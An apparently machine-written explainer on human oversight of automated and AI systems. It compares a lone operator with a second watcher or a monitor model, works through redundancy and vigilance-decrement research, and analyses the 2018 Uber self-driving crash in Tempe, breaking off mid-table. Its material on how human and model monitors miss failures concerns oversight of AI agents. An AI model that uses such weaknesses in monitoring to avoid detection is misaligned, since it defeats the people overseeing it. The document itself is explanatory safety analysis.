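# Separating the Person Who Acts from the Person Who Watches in AI Oversight

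## What it means to separate acting from watching

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and AI agents that write software all rely on it to some degree, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is ongoing observation of the system's behavior against some benchmark. Intervening is whatever a person does in response, from correcting one output to redesigning the system. This distinction leaves open whether the person who runs the system should also monitor it, or whether someone else should.

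Suppose an operator runs a machine that fails about once in every thousand actions. Her manager can leave the watching to her or pay a second person to watch. Over 100,000 actions the machine fails about 100 times, and if the operator catches 80 of those failures, she misses 20. The manager wants to know how many fewer failures would be missed with a second person watching. On the simplest assumptions, the answer is 16. On others, it is close to zero. It can even be negative, because the operator may watch less carefully when someone else is watching too.

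### Who watches what

The *operator* is the person in charge of the task, who can take over from the machine or approve its actions. A *dedicated monitor* is a separate person or model whose main duty is to watch for failures. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish a task layer (the AI system, its users and the organization around them) from an oversight layer (the people who oversee the task layer). In their hospital example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who reads the flags and decides what to do belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the decisions belongs to the oversight layer. In practice the roles overlap, since the first radiologist also catches some of the tool's mistakes, and Gaube and colleagues accept that an operator who checks individual outputs does part of the oversight.

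The cheapest arrangement is to have the operator watch alone. In its best-known failure, an Uber test car with one operator in the driver's seat struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Psychologists have named several ways a lone watcher's attention fails. *Vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare events. *Automation complacency* is insufficient checking of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails, while *automation bias* is following or relying on an automated aid instead of checking other information. An operator who must approve the machine's requests one by one can also develop *approval fatigue*, in which she approves the next request by habit after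 many harmless ones. A machine that takes 999 good actions for every bad one creates the conditions for all of these problems.

The manager might put a second person beside the operator to watch the same machine. This is called *human redundancy*, which means giving the same watching task to two or more people so that one catches what another misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, distinguishes two forms. In the parallel form, everyone watches at once, as on an aircraft flight deck. In the sequential form, people check one after another, as when one nurse works out a drug dose and a second nurse then works it out again. The second nurse may or may not see the first one's answer, and this difference matters.

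The second person can instead watch the operator, checking whether his eyes are on the road or whether he reads what he approves. She can act before the machine fails, unlike someone who looks only for the machine's failures, but she will miss a failure that an attentive operator misses. Her monitoring is also less useful if she defers to his rank or experience. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Handbook* (2009) describes a "halo effect", in which colleagues stop checking a person whose experience they respect, and a reluctance among juniors to challenge a senior's decisions.

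Finally, software can do the watching. An AI model that reviews another AI model's actions is a *monitor model*. It does not get bored, but it may share blind spots with the model under review, and the operator may become less vigilant because of it, just as she would with a human colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) note in *Lean back or lean in?* that people readily treat computers as team partners and carry social habits over to them.

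### What a second watcher adds

A *miss* is a failure the watcher does not report. A *false alarm* is a report of a failure that did not happen. Call the share of failures that the first watcher catches p₁, and the second watcher's share p₂. The first leaves a share 1 − p₁ uncaught. If the second catches her usual share of that remainder, the two together catch

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

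With both at 0.80, the total is 0.96, which accounts for the manager's 16 extra failures. Cymek does the same calculation for people who each catch 70%. Two of them together catch 91% and three catch 97.3%, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

Engineers have long used this kind of calculation for hardware. If each of two components has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million, and nobody needs to run the laboratory tests that would show it. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators reason about backups, Downer (2009) points out that this multiplication holds only under *independence*, which means that one component's chance of failing is unrelated to the other's. For watchers, it means that one person's miss does not make the other's more likely. Downer's example of what can go wrong is the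 Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer encountered a number too big to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

Two watchers can share a flaw in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the machine's 100 failures leave no trace on the screen that both people use. Each person alone still catches 80 of the 90 visible failures. Together they catch about 89, instead of the 96 they would catch if their misses were independent. The second person finds only about 9 of the 20 failures that the first one missed, though her own record looks as good as before.

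So the general formula has to replace p₂ with a different quantity, the share c that the second watcher catches *among the first one's misses*:

total caught = p₁ + (1 − p₁)c.

Independence is the special case in which c equals p₂. The value of hiring a candidate depends on c, but a manager who knows only that the candidate catches 80% of failures does not know c.

One remedy from engineering is diversity. Downer describes instruments that pair a temperature sensor with a pressure sensor, in the hope that whatever causes one to misread won't affect the other. He doubts that this ever yields full independence, because extremes of temperature and pressure tend to occur together, but he accepts that it helps. For human watchers, diversity would mean a different camera angle, different training, or a log of what the machine was ordered to do. A dedicated monitor with a copy of the operator's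 screen would help much less.

### When company lowers effort

People, unlike hardware components, know when they have a backup. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey argue in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that this knowledge alone breaks the independence assumption, because a person who knows that someone else is doing the same task may do less of it. This is a different problem from a shared blind spot, because each person misses more failures even if the two still miss different ones.

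*Social loafing* is putting in less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch list the conditions that make it worse: nobody can tell who contributed what, the partner performs well, the task seems to have little value, or one person's work merely duplicates the other's. Most of these conditions can be present when two people watch a reliable machine together. *Diffusion of responsibility* is feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* describes it as feeling less responsible when acting as a group than when acting alone. A person can watch carefully and still not act. Before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, an operator noticed that a closed valve lacked the metal disc that should have sealed it. The Department of Energy handbook quotes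 his later testimony: "It was not my job to do anything about it."

How much slackening can a pair afford? Say that each person catches a share p when working alone and a lower share q when sharing the job. If their misses stay independent, both miss a given failure with probability (1 − q)². The pair beats one person only when that is smaller than 1 − p, which rearranges to

q > 1 − √(1 − p).

For p = 0.80, the square root of 0.20 is about 0.447, so the break-even q is about 0.55. Two people who each slip from 80% to 70% still catch 91% between them. At 55% they do no better than one person did alone. At 50% they catch 75%, less than the one person did, even though the manager is paying a second salary.

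How much two watchers can slacken before the pair does no better than one person alone depends on how good each was alone. If each caught half of all failures alone, each can lose about 41% of that detection rate. The figure is 31% for people who caught 80% alone, and 9% for those who caught 99%. These limits are generous because they assume the two people miss failures independently. If both slip from 80% to 70% and the second catches only a third of what the first misses, together they catch 80%, the same as one person working alone.

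A dedicated monitor has no other task to turn to, so the operator may be the only one who becomes less careful. By the general formula, if her catch rate drops from 80% to 50% because she trusts the monitor, the monitor must catch 60% of what she now misses just to bring the combined rate back to 80%.

Working with others does not always lower effort. People sometimes work harder on simple, well-practiced tasks when others are present, or when someone can see who contributed what, and Cymek adds that some try harder to make up for a weak partner. Then q exceeds p, and the pair does better than the simple formula predicts.

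With larger groups, the result depends heavily on how one models the drop in each person's effectiveness as others are added. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could leave them less secure. In his illustration, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, three are 83%, four are 76%, and six provide no protection because each one's effectiveness has fallen to zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied in the same journal issue with a model that multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 0.15. Total effectiveness then rises to about 92% at five guards and declines only slowly after that. Bunn thought his version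 more plausible because experienced people do choose to protect such sites with large numbers of guards, but he conceded that there was no public data on the true curve. The dispute matters less for the manager's decision than it may appear to, because both models rate two watchers above one, at 84% and 87% compared with 75%.

### False alarms add up

The calculations so far count only the failures that the watchers catch. If either watcher can stop the machine, a false alarm from either one can stop it too. Veterinarians face the same problem when they run two tests on one animal, and Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, gives the formulas. If one positive result is enough, the chance of correctly passing a healthy animal is the product of the two tests' separate chances of doing so. Requiring both results to be positive instead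 lowers the chance of detecting disease, which becomes the product of the two tests' chances of detecting it.

Say that each watcher raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. Over the manager's 100,000 actions, with full independence and no loafing, the results are:

| Arrangement | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 80 | 999 |
| Two watchers, either can stop the machine | 96 | 1,988 |
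| Two watchers, both must agree | 64 | 10 |

The second watcher caught 16 more failures but raised 989 more false alarms, about 62 for each extra catch, compared with about 12 per catch for the operator alone. Someone has to look into each one, and people who hear about 20 false alarms for every real one may well start ignoring the real ones too. Requiring both watchers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the pair then catches fewer failures than one person would, so it makes sense only where a needless stop does more harm than a missed failure. If the same harmless oddities startle both watchers, their false alarms overlap and the second watcher adds fewer new ones, but there is no such benefit when their misses overlap.

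### Time and authority to act

Spotting a failure is not enough to prevent it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the causal power to change the system's behavior or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do, enough self-control to do it, and intentions that fit the role. A "mere observer" fails the first condition, as does a person whose stop button does not work. Bunn makes a related point about guards, that even the best force is no use if the attackers finish before it can respond.

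This matters when choosing between an operator and a monitor, because the operator usually controls the machine directly and the monitor often doesn't. A monitor at a remote desk has to notice the failure, decide that it is real and tell someone. If she spots 90% of the 20 failures the operator misses, but only half of her warnings arrive in time, she prevents 9 failures instead of 18. A stop button would let her act faster, but each of her false alarms would then stop the machine too.

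## Why people who only watch miss rare events: the vigilance experiments

Even with a working stop button and enough time to press it, a person monitoring an AI still has to notice the failure, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. People are poor at this, and psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, when it led to the loss of ships.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft watched radar screens for the small blips made by German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews. The practical question was how long a watch should last, and Noyes mentions radar operators on eight-hour shifts. The psychologist Norman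 Mackworth took up the problem for the Royal Air Force in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, and published his main experiment in 1948.

In Mackworth's experiment, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second, and the observer had to report when it occasionally skipped a step (Shalev 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in 100 movements. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour, or one in 150. At either rate, the skips were several times more common than the failures of a machine that goes wrong once in a thousand actions.

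Some people watched for one hour and some for two. Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them, and their detection recovered fully after the break.

Mackworth also tried giving people something else to attend to. One group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply, but having to listen for the call made them worse at watching overall. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and they were warned to expect more signals there, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate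 (2025) attribute the call's effect to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive did nothing by itself.

Hundreds of later experiments have used flashing lights, tones, blurry digits and other signals in place of the clock. The decline usually ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. A manager who tests a new monitor for ten minutes will therefore overestimate how well that person will perform over a longer watch.

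### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher's detection rate can fall because she no longer sees the signals or because she has become less willing to report what she sees. Signal detection theory distinguishes these causes. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained the theory to a symposium of vigilance researchers in 1961, and most of the field has relied on it since.

The theory assumes that every event, harmless or not, leaves the watcher with an impression of some strength. Failures leave stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary and the two kinds overlap. She reports a failure whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, her *criterion*. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a failure and the average impression from a harmless event, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow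 bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of failures she catches and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

Take the watcher who catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so her d′ is 3.17. After half an hour she catches only 70%. Over 100,000 actions with 100 failures, that fall could come about in several ways:

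| State of the watcher | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80 | 999 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 70 | 410 |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ of 2.85), same criterion | 70 | 999 |
| Unchanged, but inattentive an eighth of the time | 70 | 874 |

The last three rows have the same catch rate, which is why *Beyond detection rate* warns against relying on detection rates alone. A manager also has to count false alarms.

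Even that may not settle the matter. Klein and Feltmate point out that a period of looking away or daydreaming produces fewer reports of every kind, which is hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. For the two rates in the last row of the table, the formula gives a d′ of 2.90, apparently a loss of sensitivity, although this watcher sees as well as ever when she is looking.

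### Rare signals

In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Klein and Feltmate replotted the data and report that hits and false alarms both rose as rows with a larger disk became more common. People searching for something rare miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

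This is partly good sense. Suppose the watcher with a d′ of 3.17 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If a share p of the actions are failures, she should report one only when her impression is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a failure as from a harmless action. That rule catches 94% of failures when half of all actions are failures, but only 28% when one in a thousand is. At the lower rate, she makes about 80 mistakes in 100,000 actions, 72 of them misses. The watcher who catches 80% of failures makes more than a thousand mistakes in the same number of actions, nearly all of them false alarms.

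A monitor can therefore miss most failures while being fully alert and making very few mistakes. The watcher who catches 80% of failures is using a criterion that makes sense only if one miss is about as bad as 95 false alarms. A manager who believes that has to tell her so and accept the false alarms. If he complains about each false alarm and never hears about the misses, he is training her to raise fewer alarms and catch closer to 28% of failures.

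Expectations may also explain part of the decline over time. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found that people tended to report more signals than there were at first, then fewer as the session went on, until their reports roughly matched the true number. Practice may have led them to expect too many signals, since Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, noted that experimenters generally gave people a short practice session with signals coming much faster than in the test. On this account, some of the apparent decline is people correcting a false expectation. This gives a manager little reassurance, because an experienced monitor who already knows that failures are rare may avoid the decline only by reporting few failures from the start.

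### The dispute over the cause

People who keep watch report being bored, which is the obvious explanation for their misses, but they also show signs of strain. In a three-hour experiment in 1971, Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues found that a dull watching task raised levels of stress hormones, as did a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals. In another study, people's ratings of their fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch. People also tend to rate watching as more demanding than mental arithmetic, mostly because of the mental effort and frustration.

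In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard work. They defended the *resource-depletion* account, in which watching uses up a limited supply of mental capacity that rest restores. In the rival *resource-sharing* accounts, the capacity is still there, but the watcher gives more and more of it to her own thoughts.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested one explanation against the other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero, ignoring the letter D and its mirror image. The task had five blocks of 90 characters, with a ten-second pause after each block. During the pause, about half the students saw their accuracy score and the rest saw only a countdown.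 If watching drains a limited resource, a score might make people try harder throughout, but it should not stop the decline, since it gives them no extra rest. Yet sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without scores and by only 0.03 with them, which is hard to explain by resource depletion. However, the whole task lasted only nine minutes and one character in six was a zero, so the result is weaker evidence about long watches for rare events.

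Researchers also disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity at all. In 1977 John Swets reviewed the evidence and concluded that the criterion reliably gets stricter over a watch, and that this often explains the whole decline in detections. Parasuraman then found that sensitivity fell in his experiments only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, however, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task.

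David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many of the recent findings were artifacts. If a task is so easy that people raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower hits but can hardly lower false alarms, and the formula then gives a lower sensitivity. They asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for some participants they mixed in names of other creatures to tempt them into false alarms. When they compared only the real targets with these lures, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson's group had misread earlier research and used a task unsuited to the question. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group ignored much of the literature.

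Newer experiments vary the strength of the signal. A watcher who misses even the most obvious signals was probably not attending, so researchers can estimate lapses of attention separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults this way and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to 553 people who had done a different task and found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* did the same after testing 356 people at 40 events a minute, a pace chosen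 to reveal any loss of sensitivity.

The evidence is therefore strong for the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not for a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity may still decline in tasks that depend on memory, which is how the commentary explains McCarley and Yamani's result. Checking an AI agent's commands against an instruction from an hour ago is a task of that kind.

### Whether it happens outside the laboratory

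Students watching a clock hand for course credit differ from professionals with lives at stake, and the laboratory evidence has other weaknesses. Teichner collected 37 studies and thought none fully met his standards. He wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established". He did find a decline, which was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones. He attributed the larger decline to tired eyes.

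Richer tasks can hold people's attention better. In the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline in performance. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady too. Real control rooms are more like these experiments than like Mackworth's clock.

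However, the problem was first noticed in the field, although the radar patrols gave only an impression of failure, without a controlled measurement. Richard Johnson and Donna McMenemy came closer to one in 1989, when they put soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty. The soldiers watched from a foxhole position for silhouettes of enemy troops and fired a rifle simulator when one popped up. They became slower to detect the targets as the hours passed, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Swets found that about half of the thirty or so signal-detection studies from the 1970s came from industry, and that watchers' criteria grew stricter in those studies as well.

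This evidence is enough to expect trouble on a long watch, but not enough to assume that Mackworth's 10 percent applies to any particular job. The overall miss rate may also matter more than how steeply performance declines. Adams's subjects hardly declined over several hours, but they missed plenty of signals throughout.

### Breaks, scores and planted failures

Rest helps, but how much depends on the schedule. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely. In 1958 Herbert Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* found that after three ten-minute blocks of watching and a break, people's sensitivity in a fourth block was still below its starting level.

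Rotating monitors gives each of them a break while keeping someone at the screen. This is expensive unless they can do other useful work between turns, because Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off requires two monitors to fill one post.

Robison and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier studies in which feedback improved vigilance, and four publications reporting cases in which it did not. Even false feedback can help. The benefit can also last after the feedback stops. Soldiers who learned to spot improvised bombs with feedback did better on a later test without it, although their performance still declined during that test. Feedback is harder to give on a real job because someone has to know the right answer. If the monitor misses a failure, there may be nobody to tell her until it has caused damage.

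Planted failures avoid this problem, because the manager knows where he put them. They also make failures less rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites many experiments in which people caught a larger share of signals when signals came more often, and several in which people who began with frequent signals did better afterward, whatever the later rate. Suppose the manager adds 900 harmless test failures to the 100 real ones, and the monitor cannot tell them apart. If she is the watcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she now catches about 55 of the real failures instead of 28, and her false alarms rise from about 8 to about 119. Those figures come from the theory, and a real person may respond less, but the direction agrees with Baddeley and Colquhoun's results with the disks. The tests work by making her readier to report, so they also cause extra false alarms, and she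 has to spend time on the 900 test failures.

Better signals are a simpler remedy when the manager can get them. People detect more signals when they are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), or combine sound with an image. But this only helps with failures that the designers foresaw well enough to attach a signal to, and human monitors are there partly to catch the rest.

### A monitor with nothing else to do

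In the clock test, people had to catch the signals themselves. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied what happens when people rely on a machine to do it. Operators monitored an automated system, some of them while handling other tasks. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some operators and varied in reliability for others. Among operators who had other tasks, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures after about 20 minutes. The researchers called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. When monitoring was the only task, operators detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant.

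The likely explanation is that tasks compete for attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to whatever seems to need it least, such as a machine that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes. An operator who only watches the machine has no other task to divert attention. This is the best experimental argument for a dedicated monitor. The group that waited for Mackworth's telephone call also supports it, since even listening for a call made people worse at watching the clock.

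But Mackworth's other observers had only one task, and they still missed more signals as time went on. Relieving a monitor of other duties protects her from the kind of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues measured, but it does not stop her mind from wandering or her criterion for reporting a signal from rising. Their result does not show that she will still be efficient in the third hour of watching a machine that almost never fails.

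Overseeing AI agents may be harder than the watching tasks in the vigilance experiments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces intermediate steps faster than they can review them. The experiments suggest that this speed matters, because people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and training in the signs of fatigue, but their position paper draws on self-reports and earlier research and contains no new measurements of how detection changes over a shift.

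In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they checked an AI's work less when the stakes seemed low or time was short. Some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. These users were operators with their own work to finish. A dedicated monitor would not have their deadlines, but she would still have to review the same stream of actions.

She would also tire on the same timetable as the operator if they started work together. Their misses would then no longer be independent, even if the two never spoke. Suppose failures are spread evenly over a watch, and each person catches 90% in the first half and 70% in the second, an average of 80%. Then 1% of failures get past both people in the first half and 9% in the second. That averages 5%, slightly more than the 4% expected if each person caught 80% throughout. If the manager staggered the watches so that one person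 was always fresh while the other was tired, the share that gets past both would fall to 3% with no other change.

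## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the removal of the second operator

An operator who works alone can stop looking altogether, as one did in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Until about five months earlier, Uber had also put a second employee in the passenger seat, and the NTSB concluded that removing that person had taken away a layer of safety.

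### The last six seconds

Uber's software drove the car around a mapped loop of 11.2 miles. It detected objects by radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was going 44 mph when the radar picked up Herzberg. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

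| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified as "other", assumed stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
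| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg as she crossed the road but never predicted that she would cross it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this partly to the software discarding an object's location history each time it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or traveling along its lane like ordinary traffic. The designers also hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber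 knew that pedestrians did this, because it trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber deliberately programmed the one-second delay in braking. It worried that the software would detect emergencies that did not exist and make the car maneuver violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking at up to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) could prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. Uber had accepted that the software would miss more real emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms. It relied on the operator to catch those emergencies, but the software did not alert her until the delay had ended.

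The car had a second watcher, a factory-installed Volvo system that could detect pedestrians, warn of a collision and brake automatically. It came from a different manufacturer than Uber's driving software, controlled the brakes directly and did not require paying another person. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing center, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

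### Where the operator was looking

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. She looked down toward the bottom of the center console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash happened, one loop earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact.

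Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from the streaming provider showed her account playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The phone was out of the camera's view, but the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her throughout.

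The agency called this a typical effect of automation complacency. If so, the complacency would have had to develop over the preceding months, because the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. In laboratory watches, by contrast, detection declines within a single session. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times with the software in control, and on the night of the crash it prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds. She also chose to stream the show, which Uber's rules forbade. Misconduct and complacency are compatible explanations, since a person is more likely to risk breaking a rule when she expects nothing to happen.

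An attentive person in the car could have seen Herzberg. Four nights later, the police had an officer in similar dark clothing stand at the edge of the road with a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same Volvo at 5 mph, could see her from 637 feet away. Investigators who visited the site said the car's front-camera video makes the road look much darker than it was. Vasquez missed Herzberg because she was looking at something else. A second person might not have missed her, and in that respect the case favors a second watcher.

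### From two seats to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Accounts of the other's job differ. The NTSB's final report describes an "event tagger" with a laptop, who monitored the car's path and noted events of interest, such as unexpected maneuvers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a "co-pilot" who identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in touch with the base. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a magazine feature about Vasquez, it was ideally the driver who called out each obstacle and sign, while the passenger checked on the laptop whether the software had detected it.

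Whether Uber removed a monitor depends on which description best matches what crews did. An event tagger mainly kept records and wasn't watching the road while typing notes on a laptop. A co-pilot came closer to being a dedicated monitor, although she had other duties. In Wired's version, the driver named every pedestrian and stop sign while the passenger checked what the software could perceive. This also indirectly checked the driver's attention, because the driver had to look for these things and the passenger would soon notice if the calls stopped. That procedure would have exposed Vasquez's 26-second look at the console if the crew had followed it.

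None of these accounts mentions a brake pedal for the passenger. A passenger could perhaps have reached the red knob on the center console that turned the automation off, but pressing it only returned control to the driver.

Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began driving alone on October 25. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet on the dashboard had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that having one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. By late 2017 its cars were driving 84,000 miles a week, and employees told Wired that leaders wanted them to "crush miles". Some had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labor costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said a lone driver would typically test only more mature software.

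Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, saw Uber's decision to remove the second operator as automation complacency. In his statement on the crash, he argued that Uber had done so because everything was going so well. An operator makes the same mistake when she looks away from a reliable machine, but Uber's decision affected the whole fleet.

The remaining operator now had to tag events as well as monitor the drive. She was supposed to record unusual events on the tablet as soon as it was safe, which meant looking away from the road. Uber limited this to one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that she could mark whether the situation had been hazardous. The NTSB found that the tablet had made the work simpler but that the lone operator still had more to do than before. Although laboratory evidence that people monitor automation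 worse when they have other tasks makes this a reasonable concern, the extra work does not explain this crash. Vasquez used the tablet once on the road, about 19 minutes earlier, and had enough spare attention to follow a television show. If Uber's decision contributed to Herzberg's death, it did so because there was no second operator in the car.

### How long a passenger would have had

The NTSB wrote that the second operator "can be viewed as" a means of detecting hazards and preventing a crash, and as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. These benefits are very different, and the first depends on the second operator reacting within a few seconds.

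The car came out of a gentle curve 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before it hit Herzberg, who had just entered the lane to its left. Drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB took the end of the curve as the moment when an attentive driver could be expected to see her. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, which left a little under two seconds to react (1.9 by the NTSB's figure).

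That figure is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground each second as it slows. The police measured the car's maximum deceleration, *a*, at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. At 45 mph its speed, *v*, was 66 feet per second, so its stopping distance was

v² / 2a = 66² / 59.2 ≈ 74 feet.

It could therefore travel another 169 feet, or about 2.6 seconds at 66 feet per second, before the brakes had to come on.

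An attentive driver could use all of that time to see Herzberg and brake. A passenger without a brake had to see her, recognize the danger and shout, and then the driver had to look up, understand and act. Vasquez's own reactions give a rough idea of how long the driver's part would take. She looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so about 1.7 seconds passed between looking and braking. If she had responded to a shout at the same speed, and then braked as hard as the car allowed, the results would have been roughly as follows:

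| Passenger shouts, seconds after the curve | Brakes come on, seconds before the original impact | Speed at impact |
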